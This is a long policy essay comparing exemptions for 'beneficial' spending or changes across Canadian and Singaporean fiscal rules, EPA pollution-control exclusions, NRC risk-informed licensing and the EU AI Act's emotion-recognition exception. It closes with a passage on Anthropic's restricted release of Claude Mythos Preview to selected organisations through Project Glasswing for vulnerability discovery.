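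The September report projected that the government would balance its operating budget in 2029-30, a year later than first promised, with a fairly small deficit in 2028-29. It used figures from April and left out the summer's revenue and new spending. In its updated October forecast, the PBO expected the government to meet the target in 2028-29, with a small deficit the year before. Ryan's office was still critical of the rule, and the forecast concluded that the two anchors had "imposed limited fiscal discipline on government spending and borrowing."

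The new budget followed on 5 November. Twelve days later, the PBO found that the government would not balance its operating budget in any forecast year under more widely accepted international definitions of capital. "Whether the anchor is met depends on how capital is defined," it wrote, according to CityNews' *Federal government spending up $331.6 billion under Carney, budget watchdog says* (2026).

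Between September and October, the PBO's forecast for 2028-29 went from a small operating deficit to a $6.2 billion surplus because of new economic data and new policies. The choice of definition of capital made a larger difference in the 2025 recount, moving the balance for the same year by almost $20 billion.

The November analysis also suggests that the exemption has not yet led the government to hold down operating costs. The measures in Carney's first three spending plans cost $331.6 billion, about 60 percent of it for day-to-day operations. The PBO acknowledged, however, that the 2026 budget was tilted towards capital. Fragos said that about $90 billion of its roughly $150 billion in new measures was capital expenditure, presumably by the government's definition.

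### The ministry's replies and the proposal for outside classifiers

The finance ministry has defended its economic strategy more than its classifications. Castanet's *Ottawa's operating spending — not capital — driving deeper deficits* reported that, after the 2025 recount, Fragos said the PBO took "a narrow outlook" by examining the budget without considering its longer-term effects. He also cited Kevin Page, another former Parliamentary Budget Officer, who had given the government solid grades for its strategy and relative prudence. After the September 2026 report, Fragos called the focus on operating costs a "stricter guardrail" than a ratio such as debt to GDP.

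An operating target could be stricter than a debt-ratio target in one respect. Inflation and growth can reduce the debt ratio without any restraint by the government, whereas under an operating target the government must find revenue for each new salary or benefit. But the operating target does not limit capital spending, and the government decides what counts as capital. Narcity quotes the PBO as saying that this kind of rule does "not limit overall government borrowing" and that the definition of capital may be arbitrary or change over time.

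Nicol and Stanton had proposed in November 2025 that the government set up an independent expert body to decide which spending categories and measures qualify as capital. The body would still use a broader definition than the one in the Public Accounts, but the government would no longer apply it to its own programmes.

The proposal seems to have made little progress. Ten months later, the PBO was still asking for a published rationale and describing the classifications as the government's own.

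An expert body would probably have helped with the farm programmes, since it could have compared them and published its reasons. It would have helped less with the larger dispute, over the $47.7 billion of tax incentives, because the framework explicitly includes them as capital and experts applying it would have to count most of them too. To change that result, the body would need the power to write the definition as well as apply it. Nicol and Stanton recommended that the body determine which categories qualify, which suggests they wanted it to have at least some of that power.

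### Singapore's four conditions and one ceiling

Singapore also separates operating spending from long-term investment, which it calls development expenditure. But it exempts only a small part of that investment from its fiscal rule, which requires the government to balance its budget over each term of office. The exemption dates from the Significant Infrastructure Government Loan Act of 2021.

Canada's finance ministry studied this system when it designed its own, and the annex sets out the conditions. A project must be "nationally significant," which means that it must:

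- cost at least S$4 billion
- last at least 50 years
- benefit productivity or sustainability
- belong to the government

A ceiling of S$90 billion applies to the exemption as a whole. At the minimum cost, that is enough for 22 projects.

Three of the four conditions leave officials little to interpret. They can check a project's budget against the S$4 billion minimum and look up who owns it. Engineers might disagree about whether a tunnel will last 45 years or 55, but nobody could claim 50 years for a training course or a research grant. The condition about productivity or sustainability is as open to argument as Canada's "clear linkage," but a project that meets it must still satisfy the other three.

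Singapore also charges depreciation on these assets to the budget. A S$5 billion tunnel that lasts 50 years costs the budget nothing during construction, then S$100 million a year if the government spreads the cost evenly. The exemption therefore postpones the cost, which falls on the taxpayers who use the tunnel.

The annex compares what each country leaves out of its limit:

| Item | United Kingdom | Singapore | Canada |
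|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase of physical assets | Exempt | Exempt only for nationally significant projects | Enters the accounts only as amortization |
| Amortization | Counts | Counts | Exempt |
| Capital grants to other levels of government | Exempt | Count | Exempt |
| Capital grants to companies | Exempt | Count | Exempt |
| Corporate tax credits | Count | Count | Exempt |

Almost none of Canada's $311.5 billion would qualify for Singapore's exemption. The grants, tax credits, research support, battery subsidies and many of the housing measures pay for assets the government does not own. Most of the rest is the $51.9 billion of amortization, which Singapore does not exempt.

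The comparison is somewhat unfair to Canada. Singapore is a city-state whose national government builds its own railways and sewers, while in Canada many such projects belong to provinces and cities. If Ottawa adopted Singapore's ownership condition, a federal grant for a new transit line would count as operating spending, even though the line is public investment by any ordinary definition. This difference justifies exempting capital transfers, as the PBO does, but not a company's tax credit.

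Singapore's strictness also has drawbacks. A S$3 billion hospital that would last sixty years gets no exemption, however much good it would do, and must compete with salaries and benefits for the same revenue. If governments under pressure cut investment first, Singapore's rule protects only its largest projects. A government with a tight budget might then prefer one S$4 billion scheme to several cheaper ones that would do more good, or present several related schemes as one project to reach the threshold. Even if officials stretched the conditions this way, the ceiling would limit the exempt total to S$90 billion, whereas Canada's framework has no ceiling on what the government can classify as capital.

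## What cross-country studies measure: investment and creative accounting

One government's history can't show how much it would have invested without its exemption. Economists have tried to find out by comparing governments with and without fiscal rules, or the same governments before and after a rule changed. They have also looked for signs that governments respond to limits with creative accounting, which means recording borrowing in ways that improve the official figures but not the public finances.

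### Whether fiscal rules and exemptions change investment

Economists disagree about whether fiscal rules in general reduce or increase public investment. In a 2020 survey that Blesse and colleagues cite, about 45 percent of economists expected a reduction and about 46 percent expected an increase.

Blesse, Dorn and Lay (2023), in *Reforming EU Fiscal Governance*, reviewed 20 studies of numerical fiscal rules, 16 of which estimated the effect on total public investment. Ten found no statistically significant effect, four found that rules reduced investment, and two found that they increased it. If governments under pressure cut investment first, one would expect more studies to find reductions. But the tally doesn't include the size of each effect, and a study may find no significant effect only because it covers too few governments to detect one.

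Most of these rules did not exempt investment, and fewer studies examine those that did. Vinturis compared 185 countries, weighting those without a rule so that as a group they resembled those with one. Countries invested more, and devoted a larger share of their spending to investment, when an international body such as a currency union set limits that exempted investment. Part of the increase in the share may reflect cuts to other spending. Delgado-Téllez and colleagues found that investment-friendly rules had no significant average effect in 22 advanced economies. Ardanaz and colleagues, who followed 75 countries over time, found more benefit from such rules in emerging and developing economies.

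Studies of local governments can give a cleaner comparison, especially when a national government imposes the rule. Gregori studied Italian municipalities under national spending caps, comparing those on either side of a threshold before and after the rules changed. A separate allowance for investment growth raised investment but also reduced current spending and increased deficits. Carreri and Martínez studied local governments in Colombia under a golden rule that capped current spending. Deficits became less likely, and investment did not change significantly.

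Burret and Feld's study of Swiss cantons shows how hard these results are to interpret. Cantons recorded more investment when their balanced-budget rule covered only current spending. That could mean the exemption protected investment, but Burret and Feld attribute it to creative accounting. Pure relabeling would have lowered recorded current spending by as much as it raised recorded investment, and Blesse and colleagues report that the extra investment did not come at the expense of current spending. So the cantons may really have built more. Any study that relies on governments' own investment figures has this problem, because road maintenance relabeled as investment looks like proof that the exemption worked.

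Andersen (2023), in *Public Investment*, finds that public investment has been a fairly steady share of GDP in most EU countries since 1995. It fell in Italy and Spain after the financial crisis but held steady in Denmark and Sweden, even as they reduced their debts. He concludes that fiscal rules have not generally crowded out public investment. This evidence is descriptive, so it does not show what Denmark would have invested without any rules. EU countries also often broke the rules, and a government that ignores a limit does not need to cut investment to meet it. According to Blesse and colleagues, EU countries kept within the deficit limit in only 61 percent of years, on average, between 1998 and 2021.

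An exemption may also achieve little if a second rule still counts the spending. Caswell, Millard and Pabst (2026) criticise Britain's current debt rule for this in *Reforming the UK Fiscal Framework*, because a new project adds to debt immediately but may take up to ten years to have its full effect on GDP.

### Andersen's objections to the accounting definition

Andersen also objects to basing a rule on the national accounts' definition of investment. A company invests to earn revenue, and its sales eventually show whether the investment was worthwhile. Governments provide most services free, so their investments can't be judged by sales. The accounts also treat most spending on education, health and day care as consumption, so a golden rule based on them would favour a new school building over better teaching.

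New York City cited the lasting benefits of job training to justify borrowing for it. Andersen, by contrast, concludes that exempting investment at all is a poor idea.

In his view, borrowing for a project is not a problem up to the amount the project will repay through fees, higher tax revenue or lower spending elsewhere. A nursing home, like Buiter's parks and museums, would probably not repay its full cost. The government would have to set aside money each year to cover the shortfall, and someone would have to monitor the benefits and revenue for as long as the building lasted. Few projects are likely to repay their full cost. *Is there a Case for Sophisticated Balanced‑Budget Rules?*, an OECD working paper, finds no strong empirical evidence that public investment pays for itself.

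Andersen also doubts that politicians neglect investment more than other spending. Opening a bridge attracts cameras, whereas better teaching may take years to show results. He cites a 2015 estimate by the International Monetary Fund that inefficiency in public investment averages around 30 percent. This is a fair challenge to the assumption that investment needs protection, but it applies better to new projects than to repairs, which attract no cameras. Andersen thinks governments may neglect maintenance under the current rules. He proposes that independent fiscal watchdogs monitor investment, possibly alongside separate spending targets for consumption and investment.

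### When separate budgets are efficient

*Politics and Efficiency of Separating Capital and Ordinary Government Budgets* (Marco Bassetto and Thomas Sargent, 2006) makes the main theoretical case for a golden rule. In its model, voters decide each year how much to spend on lasting public goods, such as roads, and on services that people use up immediately. Over time some voters die or leave, and new taxpayers replace them.

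Under a golden rule, people pay for roads roughly as they use them and for services when they receive them. If taxes must cover everything at once, today's voters pay the full price of roads that others will use after they are gone, so they build too few. If the government can borrow for anything, voters can leave part of the bill for their own services to later taxpayers, so they vote for too many.

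The benefit of a golden rule depends on how quickly the population changes. If today's voters, or heirs they care about as much as themselves, will be the future taxpayers, they gain nothing by delaying the bill, and the rule makes no difference. In examples based on American population data, Bassetto and Sargent find larger gains for individual states than for the country as a whole, because people move between states more often than they emigrate. By similar reasoning, Bassetto and Lepetyuk found only a modest problem for a golden rule to solve in Europe.

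The model treats roads and services as separate goods that a government cannot relabel. A real government that relabels its wage bill as capital spending can borrow for services just as it could without the rule, so the efficiency gain disappears.

### When a limit leads to accounting tricks

Gian Maria Milesi-Ferretti (2004) modelled this kind of evasion in *Good, Bad or Ugly? On the Effects of Fiscal Rules with Creative Accounting*. In his model, a government facing a limit can change its policy or disguise it. Disguise is more likely when the public is unlikely to notice, when being caught would do the government little harm, and when complying would be painful, as in a recession.

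Von Hagen and Wolff (2006), in *What do deficits tell us about debt?*, turn this into a formula. Suppose the government wants its debt to rise by Δ but reports a deficit of only D. The amount it borrows outside the reported deficit is

S = α / (α + γ) × (Δ − D)

Here α measures how much it hurts the government to borrow less than it wants, and γ measures how much the government expects to suffer if people discover its creative accounting.

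For example, a government might want its debt to rise by 5 percent of GDP but be unwilling to report a deficit above 3 percent, which leaves a gap of 2 percent. If α and γ are equal, it hides 1 percent and closes the other 1 percent with real spending cuts or tax rises. If tricks are so visible that γ is three times α, it hides only 0.5 percent and closes 1.5 percent with real measures. If a recession then triples α, it hides 1 percent again.

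Milesi-Ferretti's model implies that a limit should probably be stricter when governments can evade part of it. More transparency is not always better, because when budgets are already very transparent, it can stop a government from letting its deficit grow in a recession, when tax revenue falls and benefit payments rise.

Visibility also deters creative accounting only if exposure has consequences. Canada's budget watchdog recalculated the government's capital spending ten days after the 2025 budget, but the government kept its own definition of that spending.

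### Debt that the deficits do not explain

The stock-flow adjustment is the change in a government's debt minus its deficit. If a government reports a deficit of 3 and its debt rises by 5, the adjustment is 2, and something other than the deficit accounts for it.

A gap can have innocent causes. A weaker currency raises the value of foreign debt, and a government may borrow now to make a payment it recorded earlier. Such differences should mostly cancel out over time. A government may also use its surpluses to buy assets instead of repaying debt. Finland did this, so its debt in 2003 was higher, by 64 percent of GDP, than its past deficits and surpluses would account for.

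A government can hide a deficit by buying shares. Suppose it borrows 10 and puts the money into a state railway. If it expects a market return, it records a purchase of shares, so its debt rises by 10 but its deficit does not change. If the money only covers the railway's recurring losses, the government should record a subsidy, which would add 10 to the deficit. Statisticians find it hard to check which case applies.

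Von Hagen and Wolff examined the 15 countries then in the EU from 1980 to 2003. The gap between the annual rise in debt and the deficit averaged 1.56 percent of GDP. Single decisions caused some of the largest gaps. In 1995 the German government took over the debts of the Treuhandanstalt, the holding company for former East German industries. Germany's statistical office wanted to count them in the deficit as well as the debt. The finance minister objected, and the EU's statistical office sided with him, so the rise in debt exceeded the deficit by more than 6 percent of GDP.

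Because gaps can have legitimate causes, von Hagen and Wolff tested whether the relationship between gaps and deficits changed when the EU's rules became binding in 1998. Those rules limited both deficits and debt, but public debate focused on the deficit ceiling of 3 percent of GDP. A government that replaces recorded deficits with other borrowing will have a larger gap and a smaller deficit. The correlation between gaps and deficits was −0.03, effectively zero, up to 1997 and −0.53 from 1998 to 2003.

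Their main regression, which allows for links between one year and the next, suggests that after 1997 each additional 1 percent of GDP in the gap was associated with a deficit about 0.25 points lower. Checks with different samples gave figures between 0.18 and 0.40. For governments whose debt was rising by more than 3 percent of GDP, which would have had the most to hide, the figure was 0.62, excluding years of surplus. Other governments showed no significant change after 1997.

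This is good evidence that governments used the gap to stay under the ceiling, but the result for governments with fast-rising debt depends partly on Greece, whose data were unreliable. With years of surplus included, removing Greece lowers the estimate from 0.51 to 0.24, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A simpler method still shows a large effect without Greece.

Their finding about recessions is harder to accept. After 1997, larger cyclical deficits went with smaller gaps, almost one for one, and von Hagen and Wolff take this as a sign that governments were hiding the effects of downturns. But official estimates calculate the cyclical part of the deficit from the state of the economy, so an accounting trick cannot reduce it. If governments hid more borrowing in recessions, we would expect larger gaps then.

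### A later challenge to the measurements

*Stock-Flow Adjustments and Fiscal Sustainability in the European Union* (Alves, Mendes and Leal, 2026) summarises several later studies. Reischmann found that governments in OECD countries increased these gaps around elections. Alt and colleagues found that the EU rules encouraged accounting gimmicks mainly in countries with less transparent budgets, as Milesi-Ferretti's model predicts. Seiferling used fuller government balance sheets and found smaller gaps that had no connection with transparency.

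Alves and colleagues argue that many claims about hidden debt come from a mistake in calculating the gap between the rise in a government's debt and its deficit. If a government runs a deficit of 5 and its debt rises by 5, the gap is zero. A researcher who adds the deficit instead of subtracting it will find a gap of 10. Large deficits then seem to come with large hidden debts, whatever the government did.

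They calculated the gap both ways for the 27 EU countries from 1995 to 2024:

| | Deficit added by mistake | Deficit subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap (% of GDP) | 2.8 | −2.4 |
| Average gap in the outer euro area, 2008–2015 (% of GDP) | 14.5 | −0.5 |
| Correlation with the budget balance before interest | −0.77 | −0.13 |

The correctly calculated gap also told them almost nothing about a country's later budget balances.

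This warning is useful, but it does not overturn von Hagen and Wolff's result. They subtracted the deficit correctly and found that larger gaps went with smaller deficits, whereas the mistake produces the opposite pattern. Governments could also have used gaps to hide current deficits even if the gaps do not predict later ones.

The average gaps in the two studies are not comparable either. Von Hagen and Wolff start from the change in debt, while Alves and colleagues start from the change in the ratio of debt to GDP, which falls when GDP grows even if debt stays the same. If debt is 60 percent of GDP and GDP grows by 4 percent in cash terms, the ratio falls by about 2.3 percentage points. GDP growth could explain most of the negative average, which Alves and colleagues attribute to privatisation, asset sales and changes in value.

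### Why relabeled investment leaves no gap

These gaps would not reveal the relabeling that a golden rule encourages. Relabeling road maintenance as investment changes neither the deficit nor the debt, so the gap stays the same. The gap also stays the same if a private company builds a hospital and keeps the debt off the public books. The evidence on creative accounting therefore comes mostly from limits on the whole deficit and is of little use for estimating how often governments misuse an exemption for investment.

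Von Hagen and Wolff's study is more relevant to exemptions for financial assets. The EU's deficit limit does not count money that a government spends buying shares or making loans, and their results suggest that governments use this exemption. Germany's old borrowing limit and Britain's current rules also treat such assets favourably.

The studies of investment have a different weakness because most countries choose their own rules. A government may adopt a golden rule because it already wants to build more, and it would have invested more anyway. Few countries have had a true golden rule, so economists often group it with other flexible rules, such as those that relax the limit in a recession. Studies of rules imposed on municipalities avoid part of the selection problem, but a town council has much less control over its taxes and borrowing than a national government.

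Two studies come closer to measuring misuse of an exemption. Strauch, as cited by von Hagen and Wolff, found that constitutional spending limits in American states led governments to shift expenditure from the current budget to the investment budget, which the limits did not cover. Christofzik and Kessing studied municipalities subject to a golden rule in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. They found, according to Blesse and colleagues, that weaker oversight led to significant and sizeable increases in debt, but they did not examine how much of the borrowing went on investment.

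## Safety and environmental rules that exempt changes said to reduce risk

Golden rules exempt public investment, such as a bridge, because it lasts, whether or not it is beneficial. Some safety and environmental rules instead exempt changes that are supposed to reduce harm, and an exemption for protective AI systems would have to work the same way. American regulators have had to handle such exemptions for pollution controls and changes to nuclear plants, and the European Union now has to do so for software that infers workers' emotions.

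### Pollution controls that also pollute

Under the US Clean Air Act, as Congress amended it in 1977, a company needs a permit before it builds a large new source of air pollution or modifies an existing one. Plants that already existed were exempt from this process, called New Source Review, until their owners modified them. Under the Act, a modification is a change to a plant's equipment or operation that makes it emit more of any pollutant. In areas that meet national air standards, a modified plant must use the best available control technology. In areas that don't, it must reach the lowest achievable emission rate and arrange cuts elsewhere so that regional emissions don't rise.

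Most equipment for cleaning exhaust gases only lowers emissions and needs no such permit, but some lowers one pollutant and raises another. A thermal incinerator, for example, destroys solvent vapours but forms nitrogen oxides. If the increase in nitrogen oxides is large enough, installing the incinerator counts as a modification and requires a permit.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had excused such projects case by case for years. In 1992 it added an exclusion for electric utilities to its regulations because a new acid rain law would soon require many of them to install pollution controls or switch fuels. A project qualified if its purpose was to reduce emissions, unless the permitting authority, usually a state agency, found that it made the unit "less environmentally beneficial." No project could contribute to a breach of national air standards, whatever its other benefits.

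Other industries got a stricter version two years later. *Pollution Control Projects and New Source Review (NSR) Applicability* (Seitz, 1994), a memorandum from the head of EPA's air quality office, allowed state agencies to exclude a project whose "primary function" was to reduce air pollution. The company needed a decision before starting construction, and the public had to have a chance to comment. If the project significantly increased a pollutant that already exceeded the national standard in that area, the company or the state had to secure cuts to offset the increase.

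Seitz also kept ordinary investment out of the exclusion. A company couldn't claim it for replacing an old boiler with a cleaner one, even though emissions might fall. A refinery also couldn't claim it for changing its equipment to make cleaner petrol, which reduces emissions from other people's cars but may raise the refinery's own. An AI exemption would likewise be for benefits outside the developer's own operations.

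Alyeska, which ran the oil terminal at Valdez in Alaska, had to install vapour controls to meet new federal standards, including one for benzene, and expected the work to increase nitrogen oxides. It asked Alaska to apply the exclusion in the 1994 memorandum, arguing that it would soon have to order equipment and that the ordinary permit process was much slower and more expensive. Reges (1995), in *Vapor Controls at Alyeska Terminal Require New Source Review*, advised the state to refuse. He wrote that a memorandum could not extend a regulation that covered only utilities, and that Alaska's own definition of a modification included any increase in emissions, not just a significant one.

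The controls in Alyeska's request were real and federal standards required them, so the request doesn't look like relabeling. But it shows why a company would want the exemption even for a project it had to carry out anyway. The exemption then saves the company money without reducing pollution any further. The Canadian tax credit has the same weakness when a company would have bought the machinery regardless.

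### The 2002 version and the end of the purpose test

In 2002 EPA replaced both versions with one exclusion for every industry, which it published in the Federal Register (2002).

| Version | Who could use it | Purpose required | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Electric utilities | Reducing emissions | The exclusion applied unless the permitting authority found the project harmful on balance |
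| 1994 | Other industries | Reducing air pollution as the primary function | The permitting authority, before construction and after public comment |
| 2002 | All industries | None, if the net effect was beneficial | The company first for listed technologies; the permitting authority first for all others |

EPA's list included scrubbers, incinerators, low-nitrogen-oxide burners and certain switches to cleaner fuels. The agency presumed these were beneficial because it had long experience with them. A company installing one had to send the authority a description of the project, the projected increases and decreases in emissions, and a demonstration that air quality would not suffer. The company could start building as soon as it sent this notice, though the authority could later decide that the project didn't qualify and halt it. For a technology not on the list, the company needed approval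 first, with a public hearing and thirty days for comment.

EPA had proposed to keep the "primary purpose" test. Industry and a state trade association objected that many projects have several purposes, and that a beneficial project shouldn't lose the exclusion because its owner also wanted to save money. EPA agreed and decided not to consider a company's motives.

There is a good case for EPA's decision not to test a project's purpose. Emissions affect people's health whatever the company's motive, and officials are poor at establishing motives. But a purpose test screens out projects whose benefits are incidental, and without one, eligibility depends entirely on the calculation of net benefit. EPA also allowed projects to qualify when they would lead a plant to run more, so the evidence included the company's forecast of its future output.

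### Comparing one pollutant with another

When two substances cause the same harm, the calculation can be simple. EPA gave the example of a factory that emits 200 tons a year of CFC-12, a solvent that damages the ozone layer, and switches to a substitute that does one-fiftieth as much damage per ton. The substitute evaporates more easily, so the factory emits 400 tons of it. Its emissions double by weight but fall from 200 to 8 when weighted by damage to the ozone layer.

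No such weights existed for most of the trade-offs that the exclusion covered. If an incinerator removes 300 tons of solvent vapours and creates 60 tons of nitrogen oxides, whether this is an improvement depends on the local air and on which harms matter most. EPA told authorities to weigh the increase against the decrease, but gave them no general ratio for comparing one pollutant with another. The agency had asked for suggestions on how to compare water and land pollution with cleaner air, received none, and decided to count only effects on air. A project that moved pollution from a chimney into a river could therefore look better than it was.

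The 2002 rule also let companies, except electric utilities, choose any two consecutive years in the previous ten and use their average emissions as the baseline. For example, a factory might have emitted 100 tons of a pollutant a year when business was good, emit 60 now, and expect to emit 105 after a project. The increase is 45 tons measured from today but only 5 measured from the good years. If the threshold for a significant increase is 40 tons, as it was for some pollutants, the increase is significant only when measured from today. EPA expected the ten-year window to affect only a small percentage of plants.

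EPA barred companies from using the same reduction twice, first to justify the exclusion and then as a credit against emissions from another project. EPA reasoned that the company had already traded the reduction for permission to increase the other pollutant. The 2002 rule exempted allowances under the acid rain programme, the programme that had prompted the original exclusion.

### Why the court struck it down

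EPA argued for the exclusion mainly on the grounds that the permit process discouraged companies from cleaning up. According to EPA's report to the president, *New Source Review*, officials of both parties and industry groups thought the process often obstructed environmentally beneficial projects. Texas reached a similar conclusion about pollution controls and adopted its own exemption in 1994 (Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, 2005). State agencies and environmental organisations that commented on EPA's proposal mostly wanted more oversight to keep companies from abusing the exclusion.

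New York, other states and environmental groups challenged the 2002 rule. In *State of New York v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2005), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit struck down both the 2002 exclusion and the 1992 one for utilities. The Act covers any change that increases emissions of any pollutant. EPA conceded that a pollution control project is literally a change, but argued that Congress had not meant to include such projects and that discouraging them would be "absurd".

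The judges did not think it inherently absurd to make a project more expensive to approve when it increases some emissions. Congress could reasonably have decided that any significant increase should go through review because trade-offs between pollutants are hard to measure. Congress also knew how to write an exemption when it wanted one, since in 1990 it had created one for certain clean coal projects. While drafting the 1970 law, it had rejected a version that would have excluded "pollution abatement facilities" from the definition of a modification.

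The ruling was based on what the statute allowed. It did not depend on any finding that companies had abused the exclusion, and Congress could still have created such an exclusion by law. Before 2002, EPA had brought complaints against 32 utilities in ten states over the permit programme, but those complaints alone don't show that any of the utilities had passed off ordinary work as pollution control. The evidence in the rule and the ruling shows that people feared misuse of the exclusion, but not that it had happened.

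The court also did not decide whether the exclusion improved air quality. In another part of the opinion, the judges acknowledged that a broader permit requirement may bring better controls but may also deter companies from replacing old, dirty technology, and said they could not judge which effect was larger. EPA later deleted the exclusion from its regulations, and its copy of Seitz's memorandum now begins with a notice that the agency no longer interprets the rules that way. Texas let projects already registered under its exemption continue without further action for the time being.

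The same judges upheld a different kind of flexibility, the "plantwide applicability limitation." A company accepts a ten-year cap on its whole plant's emissions and can then make any changes it likes below the cap without New Source Review. EPA estimated that companies would keep their emissions 10 to 33 percent under their caps to leave room for growth. Environmental groups replied that companies could set the caps too high by choosing old years with heavy emissions. That is a serious objection to the level of a cap, but a company under a cap gains nothing by describing a project as pollution control, because all of the plant's emissions count toward the limit.

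### Nuclear plants and a common measure of risk

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has an easier comparison to make, because it can express many different changes to a reactor in a single unit. Plant operators use probabilistic risk assessment, which models how equipment failures, human errors and events such as fires could combine to cause an accident. For each combination, the model multiplies the frequency of the first event by the chance that each successive safeguard fails. Adding the results for all the combinations that would damage the reactor's fuel gives the core damage frequency, in accidents per reactor per year. A second measure, the large early release frequency, covers accidents that would release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby could evacuate.

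The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 (current version *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*) describes how an operator can use these figures to support a request to change its plant's licence. Such changes include testing a pump less often, or running for more days with a backup generator out of service. The guide treats changes differently according to their calculated effect on risk, but it isn't strictly an exemption, since the operator needs the NRC's approval even for a change that makes the plant safer.

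| Calculated effect on core damage frequency, per reactor per year | Treatment under the guide |
|---|---|
| Decrease | Meets the risk criterion for core damage |
| Increase below 1 in 1,000,000 | Very small, so the NRC will generally consider it without a full calculation of the plant's total |
| Increase between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | The NRC will consider it only if the plant's total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
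| Increase above 1 in 100,000 | The NRC will not normally consider it |

The limits for large early releases are ten times lower. To get a change approved, the plant must not only meet the limits but also comply with existing regulations, keep several independent layers of protection and adequate safety margins, and monitor what happens after the change. An operator therefore can't remove a backup system just because it ranks as unimportant in the model.

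An operator can also submit several changes together. Suppose one would increase core damage frequency by 12 in a million a year and another would reduce it by 14 in a million. The first exceeds the highest limit, so it would normally fail on its own, but together the two changes reduce the frequency by 2 in a million.

This is the trade that EPA allowed between pollutants, with an exchange rate. An operator could also use it to hide a dangerous change behind unrelated improvements, so the guide attaches conditions. The changes should normally be related, for instance by affecting the same system or safety function. Reviewers look at the effect of each change as well as the total. The operator shouldn't use many small reductions to offset one large increase that creates a new major source of risk. These conditions are precautions and don't by themselves show that any operator has attempted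 such a trade.

The arrangement works partly because the increases and decreases in risk happen at the same plant and mostly affect the same people. The baseline is also a particular plant in its present state, which the NRC can inspect. No comparable risk model exists for AI. The nuclear models are also reviewed for quality, under a separate guide that endorses a standard written by two engineering societies. An NRC notice in the Federal Register (2020) says the aim is to decide whether a regulator can be confident enough in a model, or the part of it that supports a request, to rely on it.

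Measuring risks in a common unit can still mislead reviewers if the model leaves some of them out. The standard cited in the 2018 version of Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers accidents that begin while a reactor is producing power. If an operator moved maintenance from those periods into refuelling shutdowns, a model limited to such accidents would show a reduction in risk even if the change had only moved the risk into the shutdowns. Reviewers could not detect this from the calculated figure alone.

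Checking frequencies this low against experience also takes a long time. If a hundred reactors each had a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, they would together have about one such accident every thousand years. If the true frequency were ten times higher, the average gap would be a century, and several decades without an accident would not reveal the mistake. Engineers can collect good data on how often individual pumps and valves fail, but a model can still omit a way for them to fail together. An operator that wants approval also has a reason to choose favourable assumptions where the data leave room. The numerical limits make such choices easier to find and challenge, since reviewers can change an assumption and recalculate, but assessing the risk still requires judgment.

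### When monitoring emotions counts as safety

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except where "the use of the system is intended for medical or safety reasons," in the wording quoted by Wiggin, a British law firm. This exception depends on the system's intended use, not on a list of approved technologies or a numerical limit. The European Commission's 2021 proposal did not include the ban, according to Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025).

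The exception depends on what someone intends the system for. Read literally, it would not require an employer to prove that watching its staff's faces prevents any accidents. It resembles the purpose test that EPA abandoned, but lacks EPA's requirement that the project do more good than harm. If the employer's account of its purpose were enough, almost any monitoring could pass, since a manager can say that angry or anxious workers are more likely to hurt themselves.

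The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) therefore interpret the exception narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer can't use the exception to protect its property from theft or fraud. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices* (2025) reports that the exception doesn't cover general wellbeing either. A system for detecting burnout or depression among staff or students remains illegal, even though both are health problems.

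Some protective uses don't need the exception. The guidelines treat pain and fatigue as physical states, not emotions, so an airline can use AI to detect tiredness in its pilots and prevent accidents. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* lists other systems outside the ban, including those that infer emotions only from written text and those that call centres use to track customers' emotions.

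Employers have a better chance of avoiding the ban through these distinctions than through the exception itself. The ban does not cover a camera that detects drowsiness in a lorry driver, unless the software also reports that the driver is angry. A supplier could describe a product as measuring "fatigue" or "alertness" and leave an inspector to work out whether it really infers boredom or stress. The inspector can at least test what the software reports, which is easier than establishing what the employer intended.

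The employer and its supplier first decide whether the exception applies, because the Act doesn't require a regulator's approval before they rely on it. National authorities can challenge that decision afterwards, and the courts ultimately decide what the exception means, since the Commission's guidelines are not binding. The Commission published those guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the ban took effect, so its narrow reading was an attempt to prevent misuse and could not have been a response to a record of employers abusing the exception.

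Preventing misuse in this way also rules out some uses that could reduce risk. A system that reliably identified exhausted nurses who were becoming depressed might protect both the nurses and their patients, but a hospital can't use one under the Commission's reading. The Commission accepted that loss to protect workers' fundamental rights, which a count of prevented accidents would leave out.

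## AI releases and research already justified as reducing risk

AI developers already argue that some of their releases and research lower total risk, and an exemption from an AI risk budget would depend on that claim. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected organisations access to models that are unusually good at hacking, so that defenders could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Developers also carry out dangerous tests, and some research, to make AI safer. They have commercial reasons to describe their work as protective but no quota to escape, so they probably have less incentive to exaggerate than they would if an exemption were at stake.

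### Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted the company's reasons the same day. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could fix their software first.

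Anthropic chose the organisations itself. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Anthropic chose about 150 more in June, from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which presumably makes attackers less likely to get the model. Each also had code on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The criteria address both the risk that access adds and the risk it removes, but Anthropic did not estimate the size of either.

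The evidence of benefit is the number of software flaws found. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. The partners mostly did their own counting, but Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Outsiders checked some of the results from those scans.

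| Flaws in open-source software, as of 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked so far, mostly by six outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers as high or critical, including some unchecked | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

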